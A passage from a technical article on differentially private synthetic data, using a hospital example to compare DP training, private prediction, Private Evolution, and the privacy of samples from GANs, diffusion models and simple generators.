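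The hospital can avoid this by merging each patient's stays into one row or by keeping only a fixed number of stays per patient. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting whole users in most cases, and say that protecting single examples has limited meaning in real applications. Even when whole patients are protected, a fact about one patient may appear in other people's records. If five relatives' files mention the same hereditary disease, the protection for that fact weakens just as it does for one patient's five stays.

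The guarantee also covers only the steps that the accounting includes, and the hospital can break it before training starts. A marginal-based generator needs to know the possible values in each column. Benchmarks often treat these values as public, as *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does, and for census data a published codebook may well supply them. But many programs read the values from the private data. *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Datasets Over Weakly Constrained Domains* (2018) describes a survey in which everyone answers "male" or "female" except one person, who writes "genderqueer". If the generator takes its list of categories from the answers, the third category can appear in the synthetic data only if that person took part.

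Numerical ranges cause the same problem. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested this on a dataset of 4,898 wines. They picked one wine with extreme values in two columns. In one of these columns its value was 440, while no other wine exceeded 366.5. They trained 200 generators with this wine and 200 without it, using ε = 1 for preparing the data and ε = 1 for the model. An attacker then tried to tell whether the wine had been included, using only simple statistics of the synthetic tables, such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. When the software took the column ranges directly from the data, the attacker succeeded almost perfectly. When the ranges came from a source outside the data or from a differentially private estimate, the attacker did no better than chance in all but one of the configurations.

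This result is due more to the ranges than to the generators. When Ganev and colleagues estimated the ranges privately, the attack failed even with ε raised to 100 for both the data preparation and the model. In a companion study, *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), the same team found that estimating the ranges privately caused a fairly small loss in the usefulness of the synthetic data, 2.5% to 8% on average.

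Tuning also adds to the privacy loss, which is easy to forget. Suppose the hospital trains twenty generators with different settings, each at ε = 1, and keeps the best. Adding up the twenty values of ρ and converting the total back gives ε ≈ 4.8, and comparing the results with the real records adds more. DP-SGD needs a lot of tuning because the clipping threshold, batch size and learning rate all affect how well the network trains despite the noise.

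The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD assumes that each batch is a fresh random sample, but most software shuffles the records once and works through them in order. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can then be up to four times the stated one. If the hospital starts from a language model that someone else trained on public text, the guarantee covers the hospital's patients but not the people whose data was in that text.

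### What protection costs in accuracy

For tables, noisy counts usually give more accurate synthetic data than neural networks trained with noise. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a study of fairness in models trained on synthetic data, chose its generators for this reason, citing recent benchmarks in which marginal-based methods consistently outperformed GANs. Chen and colleagues left GANs out of their benchmark because GANs had a poor record. They found that AIM and a similar method, PrivMRF, produced the most useful data but ran more slowly than neural methods, which were less accurate.

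Cormode and colleagues describe a comparison of 12 methods on seven datasets in which most of the GANs failed to reproduce even the distributions of single columns. In another experiment they describe, relaxing the privacy budget did not improve a GAN trained with DP-SGD, so noise was probably not its only problem.

The ranking could still change. Marginal-based methods lose patterns that involve many columns at once, and Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model clearly beat AIM on two datasets built around such patterns. AIM remained ahead on more ordinary tables. Language models can also use knowledge from their earlier training, such as the fact that few teenagers have a doctorate, while a method based on counts has to learn this from the patients' data.

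Even the best method may not produce data good enough for the hospital. *Generating Synthetic Data with Formal Privacy Guarantees* (Schlegel, Bharath and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading methods on five real datasets from specialised fields and found a significant loss of performance at ε ≤ 4. The paper warns that results on the usual general-purpose benchmarks look considerably better. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, data generated at ε ≤ 1 is often very poor and sometimes useless.

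Small groups tend to lose the most accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 15.5 produces an error of about 3% for a group of 500 patients and 78% for a group of 20. Some methods therefore merge rare categories. Chen and colleagues describe a common rule that combines all categories with counts below 3σ. In the hospital's case, every diagnosis with fewer than about 46 patients would be grouped under "other". The rule makes the rest of the table more accurate, but researchers could not use the table to study individual rare diseases.

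Synthetic data can serve some groups badly for reasons other than privacy noise. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that the generator has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small, and that a model may fit one group's patterns well but be too simple to capture another's. They think privacy noise probably favours majorities, but note that it can have the opposite effect with some methods.

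Andrey and colleagues propose training a separate generator for each group. Each patient belongs to only one group, so the groups don't have to share the privacy budget, and the hospital needs to set aside only about 1% of it to estimate the group sizes. Separate generators can capture patterns that a shared model would miss. But the smallest group's generator learns only from that group's few records, so the method can also make that group's synthetic data worse.

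*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) found that differentially private generators could protect outliers from attack, but that they made the data significantly less useful and that there was no reliable way to predict which patterns would survive the noise. Methods such as AIM, which let researchers name the statistics they need, reduce this problem for those statistics but offer no guarantee for others.

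### Is a guarantee for the model more than a table needs?

A hospital that publishes one synthetic table and deletes the model has reason to object to these drawbacks. DP-SGD's guarantee holds even against an outsider who has seen the weights at every training step, knows every other patient's record and targets the patient whose record is most exposed. Nobody who downloads the table is in that position. Stadler and colleagues assumed in their tests that the attacker sees only the synthetic dataset, because organisations usually share the data without the model.

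Measured attacks suggest that synthetic data reveals much less about its training data than the formal guarantee permits. *TAMIS* (2025) tested membership inference on synthetic data from MST, scoring each attack by how often it ranked a random member above a random non-member, where guessing gives 50%. One version of the attack scored 50.6% at ε = 1, 52.1% at ε = 10 and 62.1% at ε = 1,000. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 would permit an almost perfect score.

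These numbers support the objection, but the hospital cannot use them to determine how much noise it can safely remove. Someone may find a better attack after the hospital has published the table and can no longer withdraw it. An average score can also hide a few patients whom the attack identifies with near certainty, so Ponomareva and colleagues prefer to measure the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. To use less noise and keep a guarantee, the hospital would need a proof that includes the model's secrecy as part of the protection. Ponomareva and colleagues consider such an analysis intractable for realistic training in general, though theorists have done it for some simple models.

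## Can the protection be applied while the records are generated?

A hospital that only wants to publish artificial records can use a model that someone else trained on public data, instead of training one on its patients. It lets the patients' records influence what the model generates, and limits each patient's influence during generation. Most research on this approach concerns text, so suppose the hospital now has 1,000 discharge letters, one per patient, and wants to publish artificial ones.

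### Noise on the finished records

The most direct approach is to train a generator without protection and add noise to its output. Clément Pierquin and colleagues write in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* that they know of no successful use of this approach in practice.

Nothing limits how far one patient can shift the output of an unprotected generator, so the noise has to cover the full range of each column. If ages run from 0 to 99, protecting a single synthetic age at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 485 years. Each additional row is another release, so for 1,000 rows the standard deviation rises to about 15,000 years. Adding noise works no better for images, because even small disturbances can make them useless.

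Two other methods bring in the randomness earlier, at a point where each patient's influence is already small.

### Private prediction

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the draw is. If the hospital put one patient's letter into the prompt and asked for a similar one, the answer could repeat that patient's history.

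Private prediction uses many letters for each artificial one. Early versions produced fewer than ten texts at a reasonable ε. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, raised this to thousands with the following procedure:

1. Divide the letters into batches of about s letters and write a separate prompt for each letter.
2. Run the model on every prompt in a batch, each followed by the text generated so far.
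3. Shift each prompt's scores so that the highest equals c, and raise any score below −c to −c.
4. Average the scores over the batch and draw the next token from the average.
5. Add that token to every prompt and repeat.

A language model draws its tokens at random anyway, and here that randomness provides the privacy. One letter can change an average score by at most c/s, so it can change the probability of any token by a factor of at most e^(2c/(sτ)). With s = 250, c = 10 and τ = 2, settings that gave Amin and colleagues good text, the factor is about 1.04. By the same rule that AIM uses for its random choice of marginals, each token costs

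ρ = ½ · (c/(sτ))² = 0.0002.

Generating each token uses the letters again, so the privacy loss adds up. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the hospital can generate about 104 tokens, a short paragraph, from one batch of 250 letters. At ε = 10, it can generate about 7,750. Once it reaches that limit, it cannot use the batch again without exceeding its privacy budget.

Privacy loss does not accumulate across batches, because each patient belongs to only one. This holds only if a letter's batch depends on that letter alone, for example on a hash of its text. If the hospital sorted the letters by date and split the list into groups of 250, removing one letter would shift later letters into different batches and could change many of the artificial texts.

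With four batches, the hospital can generate about two letters of 200 tokens at ε = 1 and about 155 at ε = 10. Smaller batches and a lower temperature reduce the number of letters. With 64 letters per batch and τ = 1.5, the same formula gives about 22 letters at ε = 10, close to the 25 that Ponomareva and colleagues give as typical for 1,000 private records. Doubling the batch size halves the number of batches but lets each one generate four times as many tokens at the same ε. Larger batches also need more computation, because generating each token requires running the model once for every letter in the batch.

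Many tokens, such as the second half of a long drug name, can be predicted without any patient's letter. Amin and colleagues therefore also run a public prompt, which contains no private text. If a noisy comparison shows that its predictions are close to those from the private prompts, they draw the token from the public prompt, so only tokens where the predictions differ use up the privacy budget. This helps most with structured records. In a test with film data at ε = 1, it raised the number of generated records from about 94 to 893, and the share with valid syntax from 81% to 95.5%.

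In their larger experiments, Amin and colleagues generated between 2,500 and 200,000 records. The smallest set was film reviews, generated at ε = 1 from 25,000 private reviews, and the largest was business reviews, generated at ε = 10 from 560,000 private reviews.

### Better text from smaller batches

Classifiers trained on this text performed reasonably well, but the text did not closely resemble the real reviews. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) measured the resemblance with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. On Yelp business reviews, two samples of real reviews scored 0.87 against each other. Text from the 2024 method scored 0.14 at ε = 10 and 0.13 without privacy protection, so the protection was not the main cause of the low score.

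Averaging causes part of the trouble. If a batch mixes reviews of a dentist and a steakhouse, the average prediction suits neither. Amin and colleagues grouped similar reviews, using cluster centres computed from Wikipedia-based text so that the grouping used only about ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget. This raised the score at ε = 10 from 0.42 to 0.45. They had already raised it from 0.14 to 0.42 with simpler changes, by putting two reviews in each prompt and using a version of the model without chat training.

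They also replaced the average with the median, which barely changes when one prompt is removed if the others agree. The reported ε then fell from 10 to about 2.3 with text of similar quality. However, this smaller ε has a different meaning because it depends on the actual reviews and the generated text. The hospital would therefore learn its value only after generating the letters and could not promise it to patients beforehand. The value is also computed from private records, so publishing it could reveal something about them.

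Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, kept the standard guarantee and changed what the method clips. Most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without seeing any patient's letter. InvisibleInk subtracts the scores from a public prompt and clips only the difference to a range from −C to C. A text of up to T tokens, based on B private letters, then costs

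ρ = T·C² / (2B²τ²).

The differences span a range about ten times narrower than the scores do, so C can be about 1 where the older method needs about 8. Since the privacy loss depends on C/B, the batch can shrink by the same factor. The hospital can also fix ρ and T in advance and solve for C. A longer text or a smaller privacy budget then requires a smaller C, and as C approaches zero, the model writes what it would have written without the patients' records.

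InvisibleInk also avoids very unlikely tokens, which tend to degrade long texts. Ordinary systems do this by drawing only from the k tokens with the highest scores. If private scores determined that list, one letter could make an impossible token possible, and no finite ε would hold with δ = 0. InvisibleInk instead builds the list from public scores and widens it by a margin of 2C/B, enough to include any token that a single letter could have moved into the top k.

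They tested the method on real discharge summaries, generating 1,000 artificial ones of up to 500 tokens at ε = 10 with a small language model. MAUVE was 0.72 with seven private summaries per text and 0.75 with 31. The older method needed about eight times as much computation for similar scores. But the public model, with no access to the summaries, already scored 0.69. The patients' records therefore improved the resemblance by only 0.03 to 0.06, at an ε that guarantees little. (These scores cannot be compared with those for Yelp, because MAUVE depends on the sample size and on the software that represents the texts as numbers.)

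The number of artificial texts is also limited, because each private letter contributes to only one of them. With seven letters per text, the hospital's 1,000 letters would produce at most 142 texts.

### Private Evolution

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, use private records only to choose among records that a public model has already generated. Their method, Private Evolution, began with images and works in rounds:

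1. Ask a public model for a set of candidate records, without using private data.
2. Match each private record to the most similar candidate and count the match as one vote.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts and select candidates with high counts.
4. Ask the model for variations on the selected candidates, and use these as the candidates for the next round.

A separate network measures similarity by turning each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar records lie close together.

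Each patient adds one vote to one count, so a round of voting uses as much of the privacy budget as measuring one marginal with the same noise. Ten rounds at ε = 1 therefore need σ ≈ 15.5, as ten marginals do. The model receives only candidates selected through the noisy counts, so everything it generates is post-processing. After the last round, the hospital could request a million variations on the selected candidates without using more of its budget.

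But a million variations would not carry more information about the patients. If 1,000 letters vote on 1,000 candidates, the average candidate gets one vote, and noise of 15.5 hides it. With 20 candidates, the average is 50 votes, so the hospital can identify the popular ones. Ponomareva and colleagues find the method practical only for synthetic datasets no larger than the private one.

The results depend heavily on what the public model was trained on. Lin and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, to imitate CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. At ε = 0.67, their images matched the quality that the best earlier method, DP fine-tuning of a similar model, had reached only at ε = 32. They then used the ImageNet model to imitate microscope images of breast cancer tissue. A classifier trained on the synthetic images was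 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.58, compared with 91.1% for DP fine-tuning at ε = 10.

Later comparisons had similar results. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a benchmark of 12 methods for synthetic images in which diffusion models trained with DP, usually after pretraining on public images, did best overall. For text, Vinod and colleagues found that a version of Private Evolution did worse than InvisibleInk on discharge summaries but was competitive in preliminary tests on Yelp reviews, which resemble text that language models have seen in large amounts. InvisibleInk had the advantage of access to the model's scores.

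According to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), Microsoft and Apple have adopted Private Evolution. For subjects that public models handle poorly, the same paper uses a simulator instead. *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) adapts Private Evolution to tables by giving a language model the column names and data types and asking it for rows.

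Writing the prompts can leak private information in a way that the calculation of ε does not cover. Good prompts describe the kind of record wanted. For Yelp reviews, an engineer can do this from public knowledge, such as the types of business and the rating scale. But an engineer who reads the hospital's letters to decide what to ask for has made unaccounted use of private data, just as a program does when it takes column ranges from the patient table.

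### Private records as seeds

Some methods start from individual private records and so keep more of their detail. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) generate artificial Reddit posts about financial hardship this way. Their program removes obvious identifiers from a real post and has a model write several versions that are more abstract. It scores each version by its similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores and selects the version with the highest noisy score. A language model then writes variations on that version, and a final filter removes the variations closest to the real posts.

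Ma and Rajtmajer state a DP guarantee for the selection step and describe the other safeguards as empirical. The guarantee treats the list of versions as fixed, but that list comes from one person's post. If a discharge letter describes a rare operation, all the abstract versions may mention it, and adding noise to the choice among them will not hide it. The final filter also reuses the private posts without noise. An ε of 1 for the selection therefore does not mean an ε of 1 for the published text. In the paper's membership inference tests, attackers did about as well as guessing, but this result does not guarantee privacy.

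### How the three budgets compare

| | DP training | Private prediction | Private Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What uses the budget | Noisy counts or training steps | Each token that depends on private records | Each round of voting |
| Cost of more synthetic records | None | More budget, or private records not yet used | None for further variations |
| What the hospital can publish | The trained model and anything it generates | The generated text | The generated records, all candidates and the noisy counts |
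| Access the hospital needs | The model's weights | The model's scores for each token | Only the model's output |

Private prediction gives an output-level guarantee, so the hospital has to keep the prompts, which contain whole letters, and the scores computed from them secret, though the language model itself may be public. The hospital could answer outsiders' requests for text only until the privacy budget ran out. Private Evolution has no secret model or scores. Its guarantee covers the noisy counts, and the public model generates everything else from them.

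The methods also differ in who handles the letters. In private prediction, the language model takes them as input, so the hospital must run the model itself or trust the company that does. With Private Evolution, the hospital can compute the embeddings on its own machines and send the company only artificial candidates.

Both methods need an adjustment when a patient has several letters, just as methods for tables do when a patient has several rows. With private prediction, the hospital can put all of one patient's letters into the same prompt. With Private Evolution, it can scale down the patient's votes so that together they have no more effect than a single vote.

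For quality, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a language model with DP in almost all cases where an organisation has tens of thousands of records and enough computing power. They suggest private prediction mainly for quick prototypes with short texts, and Private Evolution for fewer than about 1,000 records or for ε below 1. With so few records, the votes in Private Evolution are noisy, so the quality of the synthetic data probably comes largely from the public model and is weak evidence that the data reflect the patients.

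Private prediction may be more useful for small datasets than this advice implies. In a 2024 study by Amin and colleagues that used only 1,024 news articles, private prediction produced more useful examples for prompting a language model than DP fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning has to protect every text the model could ever generate, and 1,024 articles are too few to do that well. Private prediction uses the privacy budget only for the texts it releases, so a hospital that needs a few dozen letters can use its whole budget on those.

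## How private are samples from a model trained without protection?

A hospital that needs only one synthetic table could train a generator without privacy noise, publish the table and delete the model. The randomness of sampling partly hides the patients, and for one very simple generator it is enough to give the table a respectable differential privacy guarantee. For neural networks trained without such noise, researchers have proved only guarantees that are too weak to rely on.

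### A generator with one private number

Suppose the table has a single column, a blood test result for each of n patients, scaled so that most results lie within a few units of 0. The hospital replaces any result below −d with −d and any result above d with d, then computes the mean. It draws each synthetic result from a normal distribution with this mean and a publicly known variance σ². The mean is the only part of the generator that comes from the patients' data. Neunhoeffer and colleagues (2024) analyzed this generator.

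One synthetic result equals the patients' mean plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The hospital would publish exactly the same thing if it set out to protect the mean by adding noise. Replacing one patient's result can move the mean by at most 2d/n, so a single synthetic result has ρ = (2d/n)²/(2σ²). Values of ρ add up, and n_syn synthetic results together have

ρ = n_syn · 4d² / (2n²σ²).

With 1,000 patients, d = 4 and σ = 1, publishing 1,000 synthetic results gives ρ = 0.032, or ε ≈ 1.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Publishing 15,625 gives ρ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 5.3. Publishing more results weakens privacy because an outsider can learn about the patients only by averaging the synthetic results, and a larger sample makes that average more precise. The average of 1,000 results has a random error of about 0.032, four times the 0.008 by which one patient can move the mean. With 15,625 results, the error falls to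 0.008 and hides one patient's effect less well.

The guarantee holds even if the real results do not follow a normal distribution, although researchers may then draw wrong conclusions from the synthetic ones. It requires limiting the range of the results, because otherwise one extreme result could move the mean by any amount. Under this formula, a hospital with twice as many patients can publish four times as many synthetic results at the same ρ.

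The model itself has no finite ρ. Its only private parameter is the exact mean, and an outsider who knows the other 999 results can use it to calculate Mary's. The table's guarantee weakens as the table grows, because the average of the synthetic results gets closer to the exact mean. Offering unlimited samples from this generator therefore amounts to publishing the model.

### When the variance also comes from the patients

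In practice, the hospital would usually have to estimate the variance from the same patients. The formula for the mean then uses the estimated variance s² instead of σ², so ρ depends on the private data. Neunhoeffer and colleagues point out that the hospital can then no longer publish ρ without revealing something about the patients.

A more serious problem is that no useful bound covers every possible table. Suppose all 1,000 patients have a result of 0. The estimated variance is then 0, and so is every synthetic result. If one patient has a result of 4 instead, the estimated standard deviation is about 0.13, and the synthetic results are scattered around 0.004. One synthetic result is enough to tell the two tables apart with certainty. The hospital could rule out this case by setting a public minimum for the variance.

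Even in an ordinary table, the variance can reveal more than the mean does. One patient can change s² by up to 4d²/n, which is 0.064 in the example. If s² is about 1, the variance of 1,000 synthetic results has a random error of about 0.045. In the worst case, one patient's effect on the variance is larger than the random error that should hide it, whereas its effect on the mean was a quarter of the mean's random error.

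The accounting also changes, because zCDP requires a bound at every α and no longer applies. When two normal distributions differ in variance, their Rényi divergence is infinite for large enough α. Neunhoeffer and colleagues instead derive a separate (ε, δ) bound for the variance and add it to the bound for the mean. They expect a table with several columns to behave like the simple case if all variances and correlations are public, and to be much harder to analyse if they are not. They leave the question open for generators that do not assume a particular distribution.

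### A guarantee for GANs

In their 2021 paper on GANs, Lin and colleagues proved a guarantee for a far more complicated generator. If a GAN trains on n records without protection and releases n_syn samples, the samples satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any ε above 0, with δ roughly equal to

2BΓ · n_syn / (n · ε(1 − e^(−ε))).

Here B is the largest output of the discriminator, the GAN's second network. Γ measures how hard it is to express the difference between two generators in terms of discriminators, and it equals 1 for some designs.

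The theorem assumes that the discriminators' outputs are bounded and that a small change in a discriminator's weights causes only a small change in its output. The discriminators must also be able to express the difference between any two generators the training could produce. Lin and colleagues note that this holds if the generators are invertible networks and the discriminators have two more layers than the generators. Finally, the trained generator must match its training table almost perfectly, as judged by the discriminators.

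The proof compares generators trained on two neighbouring tables:

1. Only one record differs between the tables, so the average output of any discriminator differs by at most 2B/n.
2. Each generator closely matches its own table, so the two generators are also within about 2B/n of each other.
3. Because the discriminators can express any difference between generators, this limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The divergences in the two directions add up to at most Γ times the distance in step 2.
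4. Drawing n_syn independent samples multiplies the total by n_syn.
5. If the average log-ratio is small, the log-ratio can exceed ε only rarely. The probability that it does is at most the total from step 4 divided by ε(1 − e^(−ε)), and this probability becomes δ.

The result is weak. With B = Γ = 1 and 1,000 patients, one synthetic record has δ ≈ 0.003 at ε = 1. For 1,000 synthetic records, the formula gives a δ above 3, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁵ for them would require an ε of about 200,000.

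### The comparison with publishing real records

If the hospital publishes n_syn of its n real records, chosen at random, the release satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n_syn/n. The inventors of differential privacy rejected this kind of "lottery". The GAN theorem gives the same rate with a larger constant, so it does not rule out that the GAN is also publishing randomly chosen real records. Lin and colleagues conclude that hospitals would need further techniques, such as DP-SGD, to get a meaningful guarantee.

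They also prove a converse for a single synthetic record. They take two tables that differ in one record, chosen so that some discriminator easily tells the two versions of that record apart. Each generator matches the table it was trained on, so the two generators must differ by order 1/n. Therefore, when ε is of order 1/n or less, δ must be at least of order 1/n.

Because of that condition on ε, the converse does not apply at ordinary values such as ε = 1. When the blood test generator releases one synthetic result based on 1,000 patients, δ is about 0.003 at ε = 0, which is of order 1/n, as the converse suggests, but it is practically zero at ε = 1. Releasing one real record chosen at random gives δ = 0.001 at every ε. A GAN could behave like either, and the theorem does not determine which.

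The privacy of the samples depends largely on whether the generator smooths over rare records or reproduces them. A generator that copies the table's frequencies, as in Reiter's example, gives a unique patient's combination of values a probability of 1/n, so δ is at least 1/n at any ε.

### Independent patients and arbitrary tables

Lin and colleagues state their theorem for records drawn independently from one population, but differential privacy has to hold for any two neighbouring tables, including tables that no plausible population would produce. The theorem can still meet this requirement because, before training, the program draws k records at random, with replacement, from the hospital's table and trains only on those. Each table thus serves as its own population. The proof requires only that the draws from the table are independent, so the patients themselves don't have to be.

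But the generator then has to match both tables in every neighbouring pair, however strange they are, with an error well below 1/n, because a larger error would outweigh the effect of the one record that differs. Drawing only k records causes an error of C/√k, where C is a constant, so k must grow at least as fast as n². For a discriminator with 10,000 weights whose output changes no faster than its weights do, C exceeds 400,000, so a hospital with 1,000 patients would need more than 10¹⁷ draws. Imperfect training adds further error, which need not shrink as the hospital adds patients.

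### Discrete diffusion models

*On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models* (Wei, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) found that δ is again of order n_syn/n for diffusion models that generate categories, such as diagnoses, under assumptions about how well the model has trained. For a single sample, the paper gives an example in which δ is at least 1/(6n) at ε = 0.04. The example is a table where all but two patients are identical, and those two share another set of values. Removing one of them roughly halves the frequency of that set, so the example is a problem for small ε but not necessarily for ε = 1.

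Their analysis is more detailed than the GAN theorem. They mostly use per-instance differential privacy, which applies the usual inequality to one particular table and one patient. The hospital can therefore calculate a separate bound for each patient, and patients who resemble few others get the weakest protection. The hospital has to keep these bounds secret because they depend on the private records.

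Wei and colleagues suggest leaving out the patients with the highest risk before training. In their experiments, classifiers trained on the resulting synthetic data sometimes improved, probably because the removed patients were outliers. However, a bound calculated for a fixed table does not cover the choice of whom to remove.

Diffusion models remove noise in steps, and most of the leakage occurs in the last few. If the hospital stopped earlier and released records that still contained some noise, δ would be of order n_syn/n². For one record from a model trained on 1,000 patients, δ would be about one in a million instead of one in a thousand, ignoring constants. For 1,000 records, δ would again be about one in a thousand. Stopping early also makes the data less accurate.

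### The bound on membership inference

The second theorem in Lin and colleagues' paper is far more encouraging. It concerns an attacker who can draw unlimited samples from the GAN, and so knows its output distribution exactly, but cannot see its weights. The attacker receives one record and must decide whether it came from the training table or the general population.

To analyse this, Lin and colleagues assume that training selects weights at random, with a probability that depends in a specific way on how well the weights fit the training records. Under this assumption, to anyone who knows only the generator, a training record has the same distribution as a synthetic one. The attacker must then tell whether a record comes from the generator's distribution or the population's. Whatever rule the attacker uses, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most r, the total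 variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of records.

A GAN that generalises well has an output distribution close to the population's, so r is small. The error from having only n training records, measured by the distance the discriminators define, shrinks as n^(−1/2). Converting that distance to total variation distance takes a square root, which leaves a bound on r of order n^(−1/4). To halve the bound, the hospital would need 16 times as many patients.

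The paper's abstract applies this rate to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the score for ranking members above non-members that *TAMIS* used. Guessing gives 0.5, so the AUC itself cannot shrink towards zero. The bound is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + r − r²/2,

and what shrinks as n^(−1/4) is the excess over 1/2. If r is 0.1, for example, the AUC is at most 0.595.

Unlike the first theorem, this one requires the patients to be independent draws from a population. It also makes a strong assumption about training, which Lin and colleagues say is unlikely to hold strictly in practice. The constants are again a problem, because with the discriminator described above and other factors set to 1, the bound on r would fall below 1 only with about 10 billion patients. The theorem explains why attacks should get harder as training sets grow, which earlier experiments had found, but a hospital can't use it to calculate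 its risk.

### Why the same release can look both weak and strong

When the number of samples is unlimited, the first theorem gives no guarantee, while the second implies that membership inference barely works if the training set is large enough. Both theorems can hold for the same GAN, and the blood test generator shows how, without any assumptions about neural networks.

Suppose the results in the population follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the hospital releases so many synthetic results that anyone can work out the exact mean of its 1,000 patients. An attacker who knows the other 999 results can then calculate Mary's exactly, so the release provides no differential privacy.

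An attacker might know the population's distribution and the patients' mean, but none of the individual results. This attacker is given a random person's result and has to decide whether the person was a patient. The patients' mean typically differs from the population's by only about 0.03, so results from patients and from other people look almost the same. On average, the best possible attack has a true positive rate about one percentage point above its false positive rate.

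The two attackers differ in what they know and whom they target. Differential privacy covers even the most exposed person in any table, whereas the membership theorem is about a person chosen at random. If the hospital publishes one patient's full record and nothing else, that patient loses all privacy. Yet an attacker who looks for exact matches has a true positive rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate near zero, which gives an AUC of 0.5005, barely better than guessing.

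An attacker can learn Mary's result without knowing the other 999. Exact means from before and after she joins the table would reveal it to anyone who knows the number of patients, much as two counts revealed whether Mr X had the sickle cell trait. Mary therefore has little reason to be reassured by an average over all patients, especially if her record is unusual. The average is more useful for predicting how well typical attacks will do, and the hospital can't use it to decide what it can promise each patient.

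### Generators designed to need no added noise

Because ordinary training gives such weak guarantees, some researchers have designed generators for which the randomness of sampling is enough to protect privacy. *Private Sampling* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2021) starts from the condition that changing one patient changes the probability of every possible synthetic record by a factor of at most e^(ε/k). Under this condition, k independent synthetic records satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0, because the k factors multiply to at most e^ε. The blood test generator does not meet the condition and needs a δ above 0, because the ratio between two shifted normal distributions has no upper limit far from the mean.

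Their method works on tables of yes/no columns. The program picks a large set of possible records at random, without using the patient table. It weights these records so that they have the same marginals as the patient table, then draws the synthetic records according to the weights. Weights that match the marginals exactly are very likely to exist if the patients come from a population that is spread widely enough over the possible records, and if the table and the random set are both large enough.

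Matching alone is not private, because suitable weights don't exist for some tables. If a table that has them were changed one patient at a time into a table that doesn't, at some step a single patient would determine whether the program succeeded. The program therefore moves the target marginals towards those of a uniform distribution until a solution exists. It also keeps every weight between fixed limits and picks the solution closest to uniform. With these changes, one patient can shift the weights only slightly. The privacy guarantee then holds for any table, but the accuracy guarantee still requires patients drawn independently from a suitable population.

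With 100 yes/no columns, the method would need well over 70 billion patients to produce even one synthetic record. The marginals for single columns and pairs amount to 5,051 statistics, and the random set needs about 280,000 records. The number of synthetic records has to stay far below √n divided by the size of that set, where n is the number of patients.

Adding noise requires far fewer patients. In a companion paper, *Privacy of Synthetic Data*, Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2021) use a similar random set but add Laplace noise to the statistics before fitting the weights. By their formulas, about 13 million patients are enough for ε = 1 and a 95% chance that all 5,051 statistics are accurate to within 0.08. The weights are then differentially private, so the hospital can publish them or draw any number of records from them.

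Many diffusion models add Gaussian noise at each step while they turn random noise into an image. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, count this noise towards privacy. They use a weighted average of the private images at each step, rather than a network trained on them, and give more weight to images that resemble the one being generated. They limit how much each private image can contribute, so each step adds Gaussian noise to a bounded average, as the blood test generator does.

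The last steps add the least noise and therefore cause the most privacy loss. Cheng and colleagues use the private images only in the earlier steps and finish the image with a network trained on public images, which is post-processing. To reduce the privacy loss further, they use a small random subset of the private images for each generated image. They keep the same subset throughout, because the image's content kept changing when they drew a new subset at every step.

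When they replaced a trained network with an average of this kind in the middle steps, the finished images kept their general content but lost much of their individual detail. Their guarantee does not cover a network trained on the private images, because nobody has found a practical way to bound how much one training image can change such a network's output.

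## Does keeping a protected model secret make its samples safer?

A hospital can train a model with noise, which gives the model a differential privacy guarantee, then keep the model secret and publish only synthetic records. Generating the records is post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee, so they are at least as private as the model. If they are more private, an effect called privacy amplification, the hospital could use less noise in training for the same level of protection. Researchers have proved amplification for a few simple generators. Depending on the generator and the number of records, secrecy removes between none and nearly all of the privacy loss.

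### A mean drawn once

One change to the blood test generator shows the effect. The hospital computes the mean of its n patients' results, X̄, then draws a new mean μ* once from a normal distribution with mean X̄ and variance σ²/n. It uses μ* in place of X̄, drawing every synthetic result from a normal distribution with mean μ* and variance σ². Neunhoeffer and colleagues include this generator in their analysis because it follows Rubin's original method, in which the draw of μ* represents uncertainty about the true mean. The draw also protects the patients because it is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to X̄.

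If replacing one patient's result changes X̄ by at most Δ, publishing μ* gives ρ = nΔ²/(2σ²). With 1,000 patients, results limited to the range −4 to 4, and σ = 1, Δ is 0.008 and ρ is 0.032.

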